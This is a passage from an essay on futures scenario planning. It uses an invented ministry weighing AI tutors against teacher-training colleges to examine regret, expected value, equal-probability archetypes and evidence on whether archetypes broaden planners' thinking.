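Any of these can be false. The class may be present inside a longer story or under an unexpected name. For example, two of the ten endings in the Centre for Future Generations' chart fit the discipline archetype, but the chart doesn't show this.

Whether a future is possible depends heavily on the end date. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, point out that the range of possibilities is much smaller over a short period, because causes take time to combine into real change. Planners sometimes have good grounds for leaving a class empty. Hines and colleagues recount that Pierre Wack's team at Shell wrote two groups of scenarios in 1971, one of which continued the oil industry's existing pattern. By 1973 the team had concluded that this pattern could not last and dropped that group.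 The oil crisis began in October 1973.

A missing class may also make no difference to the decision. No hospital plan works better than any other after human extinction, so an extinction scenario can't help a hospital choose between plans. It could still matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to let a company train a dangerous model.

If all three conditions hold, the planners should add a scenario. If the future could not happen in time or would change nothing, they should say why they left it out, so that others can dispute the reason. If it matters but they lack the time, knowledge or authority to write the scenario, they should claim less for the set. Hobbs and colleagues did this when they wrote that the OECD's scenarios were not collectively exhaustive.

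### Teachers or AI tutors

In an invented example, an education ministry is planning for the ten years to 2037. Its "AI plan" closes half of the country's teacher-training colleges and spends the money on AI tutors. Its "teacher plan" keeps the colleges open and buys fewer tutors. The ministry scores both plans from 0 to 10 in three futures:

- **Growth:** the economy expands and AI tutors do much of the routine teaching.
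- **Transformation:** machines do nearly all paid work, and schools no longer prepare most children for jobs.
- **Restraint:** parents persuade parliament to reserve teaching for people.

| | Growth | Transformation | Restraint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Teacher plan | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Including the restraint scenario leaves the choice open. The AI plan is better in every other case, so without that scenario the ministry has no reason to ask how likely each future is.

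One way to choose is to compare each plan's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan in the same future. The AI plan's largest regret is 7, under restraint, and the teacher plan's is 3, under growth. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid a serious mistake would therefore pick the teacher plan.

But regret takes no account of probability. A scenario in which a solar storm destroys every computer in the country could count against the AI plan just as heavily, however unlikely it was. The ministry should therefore also consider expected value, which weights each score by its probability. If p is the probability of restraint, and growth and transformation share the rest equally, the expected values are:

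AI plan: 9 × (1 − p)

Teacher plan: 6.5 × (1 − p) + 7 × p

The teacher plan has the higher value when p is more than 2.5/9.5, or about 26%. This threshold depends little on the equal split between growth and transformation, since it is 30% if growth takes all the remaining probability and 22% if transformation does. The ministry therefore doesn't need a precise forecast, as long as it can judge whether the probability of restraint is clearly above or below about a quarter.

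Considering the restraint scenario may also lead planners to a plan that nobody had proposed. Suppose the ministry closes only a few colleges, buys most of the tutors and pays retired teachers to stay on a register. It scores this mixed plan 9 under growth, 7 under transformation and 5 under restraint, so the largest regret is only 2. With the same equal split, the mixed plan has the highest expected value of the three when the probability of restraint is between about 17% and 43%. At 20%, the ministry would choose the mixed plan, whereas with only the original two it would have chosen the AI plan. When planners ask whether a missing class would change a decision, they should therefore allow for options they have not yet thought of.

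### Equal attention and equal probability

Dator writes that in the long run all four generic futures "have equal probabilities of happening", and concludes that people should consider them in equal measure. Taken literally, equal probabilities give each class a 25% chance. If the ministry's original two plans also score the same under collapse, the teacher plan wins by half a point.

However, this result depends on the number of classes. If the ministry splits growth into fast and slow growth, with the same scores for both, each of the five classes has a 20% chance, and the AI plan wins by 0.2 points. The ministry's best choice has changed even though it has learned nothing new about the world. The typology that Hunt and colleagues used has three broad types of world, so equal probabilities would give each a one-third chance. Assigning equal probabilities requires a reason to prefer one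 way of dividing up the future, and Dator's paper does not give one.

The phrase "in the long run" is also unclear. Dator's collapse class includes extinction, which is permanent. If the chance of extinction were a constant 1% per century, the total chance would pass 25% after 29 centuries and keep rising, so the four shares could not stay equal. Equal shares don't make sense in the short run either, since hardly anyone would give a posthuman Earth a 25% chance of arriving next year.

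Derbyshire and colleagues object more generally that probabilities are acceptable only where people can list every possibility, which they think people can rarely do. On this view, neither Dator's 25% nor any other figure has a basis. That seems too strict for the ministry's question, because there are only two possibilities: parliament will reserve teaching for people or it won't. The objection is stronger against the scores, because growth and transformation stand in for every future without the law, including many that nobody at the ministry has imagined.

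Giving each class equal attention is much easier to defend than giving each equal probability. Planners already think a good deal about continued growth, and they can't judge how likely or damaging a future would be if they have never examined it. They could spend an hour on each class and then give the classes very different probabilities. Dator's workshops seem to work this way, since each group has to say how probable its future is, which would be pointless if the answer were always 25%.

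Past frequencies might provide better probabilities, but the existing counts are of limited use. Among the 25 completed scenario sets that Hines and colleagues studied, new equilibrium was the most common outcome and the baseline was the least common. But if all four outcomes were equally likely, differences at least as large as these would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the data can't rule out equal probabilities, or many unequal ones. The counts also don't show how often restraint occurs, because Houston's new equilibrium includes compromises by people who want growth to return.

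Frequencies from one field may not apply to another, because some fields change much faster than others. Hines and colleagues cite research by Fine that rated tobacco and petrochemicals as slow industries and semiconductors and personal computers as fast ones. How often a slow industry was transformed within ten years is weak evidence about AI.

The ministry would do better to count closer cases. It could list technologies that schools and hospitals could have used profitably, and check how often a law kept them out for at least ten years. It should draw up the list before looking at the outcomes, because people remember famous bans and forget the ones that never passed. Suppose it finds six such laws among 40 technologies, or 15%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%, so the true rate could be above or below either threshold, 17% or 26%. The count would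 still make a 50% chance of restraint hard to defend.

### Do archetypes widen people's thinking?

UNDP recommends the Houston classes as a "broader exploration of possible futures" than the two-by-two method. Nobody appears to have tested that claim in a controlled experiment. Derbyshire and colleagues say that experiments on any kind of scenario planning are extremely rare and that researchers have tested few of its more than twenty methods.

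The closest thing to a direct test is a small pilot study by the futurists Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz, which appears in *CLA 2.0*, a collection edited by Inayatullah and Milojević (2015). They took material from a finished project on the future of civil society in Britain and Ireland and ran it through four methods in two workshops. The participants were colleagues at a futures consultancy and a few guests. The methods were:

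- **Two-by-two:** the standard square.
- **Causal layered analysis:** participants dig below everyday claims to the worldviews and myths behind them, then change those to create new futures.
- **The Manoa method:** participants trace the effects of several emerging changes and see what happens where they collide.
- **Archetypes:** each pair of participants receives a ready-made type of future and adds details.

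The four methods produced very different scenarios. The two-by-two square gave coherent worlds but few surprises, and causal layered analysis went deepest. Curry and Schultz judged archetypes "perhaps the least successful approach". The archetype scenarios were clearly distinct, but they contained little about how each future might come about. Participants had received the archetypes in advance and still needed explanations, though they found it useful to discuss which driving forces belonged in which class.

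The archetype group also skipped collapse because time was short. Curry and Schultz conclude that archetypes guarantee consideration of a specified range of worldviews, but their workshop shows that this is true only if someone insists that the group fill every class.

The pilot is weak evidence against archetypes. Curry and Schultz relied on their own impressions and participants' comments, did not measure how widely anyone thought before and after, and had little time for each method. Schultz had also developed the Manoa method. The pilot used an older list of six archetypes, with separate green and spiritual futures, so the result may not apply to Dator's four or to the Houston classes.

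A larger study offers indirect support for including unfamiliar futures. *Repositioning People in Creative Futures* (Velasco, Popper and Miles, 2021) analysed seven workshops on the future of European research, with 73 participants from industry, universities, government and other groups. Participants discussed two scenarios with gradual change and two with deeper change, and suggested opportunities, threats and recommendations. The published totals work out at about 2.0 ideas per person for the gradual scenarios and 2.6 for the deeper ones. Participants also had about 50% more ideas in the deeper scenarios that came up in no other scenario and from no other type of group.

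Velasco and colleagues call the two deeper scenarios "transformational", but both are closer to Dator's discipline archetype. In one, societies limit their activities to what ecosystems can bear, and in the other, well-being replaces the usual measures of progress. The study therefore offers some evidence that people have more ideas when they consider a discipline future than when they consider continued growth.

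But the evidence is tentative. Velasco and colleagues could not test the differences for statistical significance, and the groups partly chose which scenarios to discuss. Research funders showed the opposite pattern, offering the most ideas in a market-led scenario and the fewest in the one with ecological limits. Velasco and colleagues also suspect that a scenario can be too extreme, because people who face total disaster may decide that nothing can be done.

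More ideas are not necessarily better ones. The University of Twente's *The science of success* (2018) describes an experiment in which about 70 students developed business options. Half used scenarios, though not archetypes, and the other half used SWOT analysis, which lists an organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The SWOT options were better and slightly more novel on average, but the scenario options varied more in quality, so more of them were among the best. A wider spread usually means more bad options too, which matters less if somebody sorts them afterwards.

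In 1993 Paul Schoemaker proposed that scenarios widen the range of outcomes people consider likely, because a detailed story seems more probable than it should. Derbyshire and colleagues report that three experiments by other researchers did not find this effect, and neither did their own. Scenarios may still widen thinking in some other way.

A proper test of archetypes would randomly assign planners to use archetypes, a two-by-two square or no method. Readers who didn't know which group had written each scenario would then sort the scenarios into classes. The researchers would also need to check whether the planners changed their plans, because a group given four classes will write about four classes.

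### Clichés, token scenarios and full boxes

FoAM warns that without careful guidance the four futures can become "unimaginative cliches". A writing exercise suggests that this happens easily. In *Instant Futures*, Kloetzer and Kloetzer (2025) asked 88 students to describe a place they knew well in 30 years' time, first as they would hate it to be and then as they would like it to be. Almost 80% of the undesirable versions used a familiar science-fiction idea, most often a dead, polluted world, while only about 20% of the desirable versions drew on science fiction. The students had ten minutes for each text and had already been given an introduction to science fiction, which probably raised the numbers. They weren't given archetypes, so the study can't show whether archetypes make clichés more or less common.

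Filling a class with a cliché can do more harm than admitting that it is empty. Suppose the education ministry fills its restraint class with a country that has returned to horses and carts. Officials will reasonably give that future a tiny probability, choose the AI plan and believe they have considered restraint. But they will not have considered a law about teachers, which could pass while everyone keeps their cars and phones.

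The ministry can start from the decision by asking what would make the AI plan fail, and then look for the most ordinary way that could happen. *Beyond archetypes* suggests learning from literary fiction, which can convey slow and ambiguous change better than a stock plot.

A scenario that planners add only to fill an empty class may avoid cliché and still be too vague to use. Planners can test it by checking whether a reader could score each plan under it. "Society turns against AI" fails, because nobody could tell from it whether schools need more teachers. A usable version would say which jobs a new law covers, when parliament passes it and whether schools get time to adjust. If planners can't supply these details, they should narrow their claims about the set of scenarios instead of adding a token paragraph.

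Adding a scenario also leaves readers less attention for the others. The ministry could make room by shortening the growth and transformation scenarios, since the AI plan does better than the teacher plan in both, though it might need the full versions for a different decision.

Filling all four boxes can still make planners too confident, as EY's four titles could. Even a well-written scenario covers only a small part of its class. The ministry's restraint scenario, for example, covers a national law but leaves out an international treaty that stops AI tutors from improving after 2028. Under such a treaty, the AI plan might score 5 instead of 0. Curry and Schultz found that the sense of coverage from a two-by-two square is "partly an illusion", and four boxes named after archetypes can create the same illusion.

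The ministry can reduce this danger by recording "one scenario, about a national law on teaching" instead of ticking a box for discipline. It can also ask how each plan would perform if none of its scenarios came true. The register of retired teachers, for instance, would help if a cyberattack shut down the AI tutors for a term, although none of the ministry's scenarios includes such an attack.
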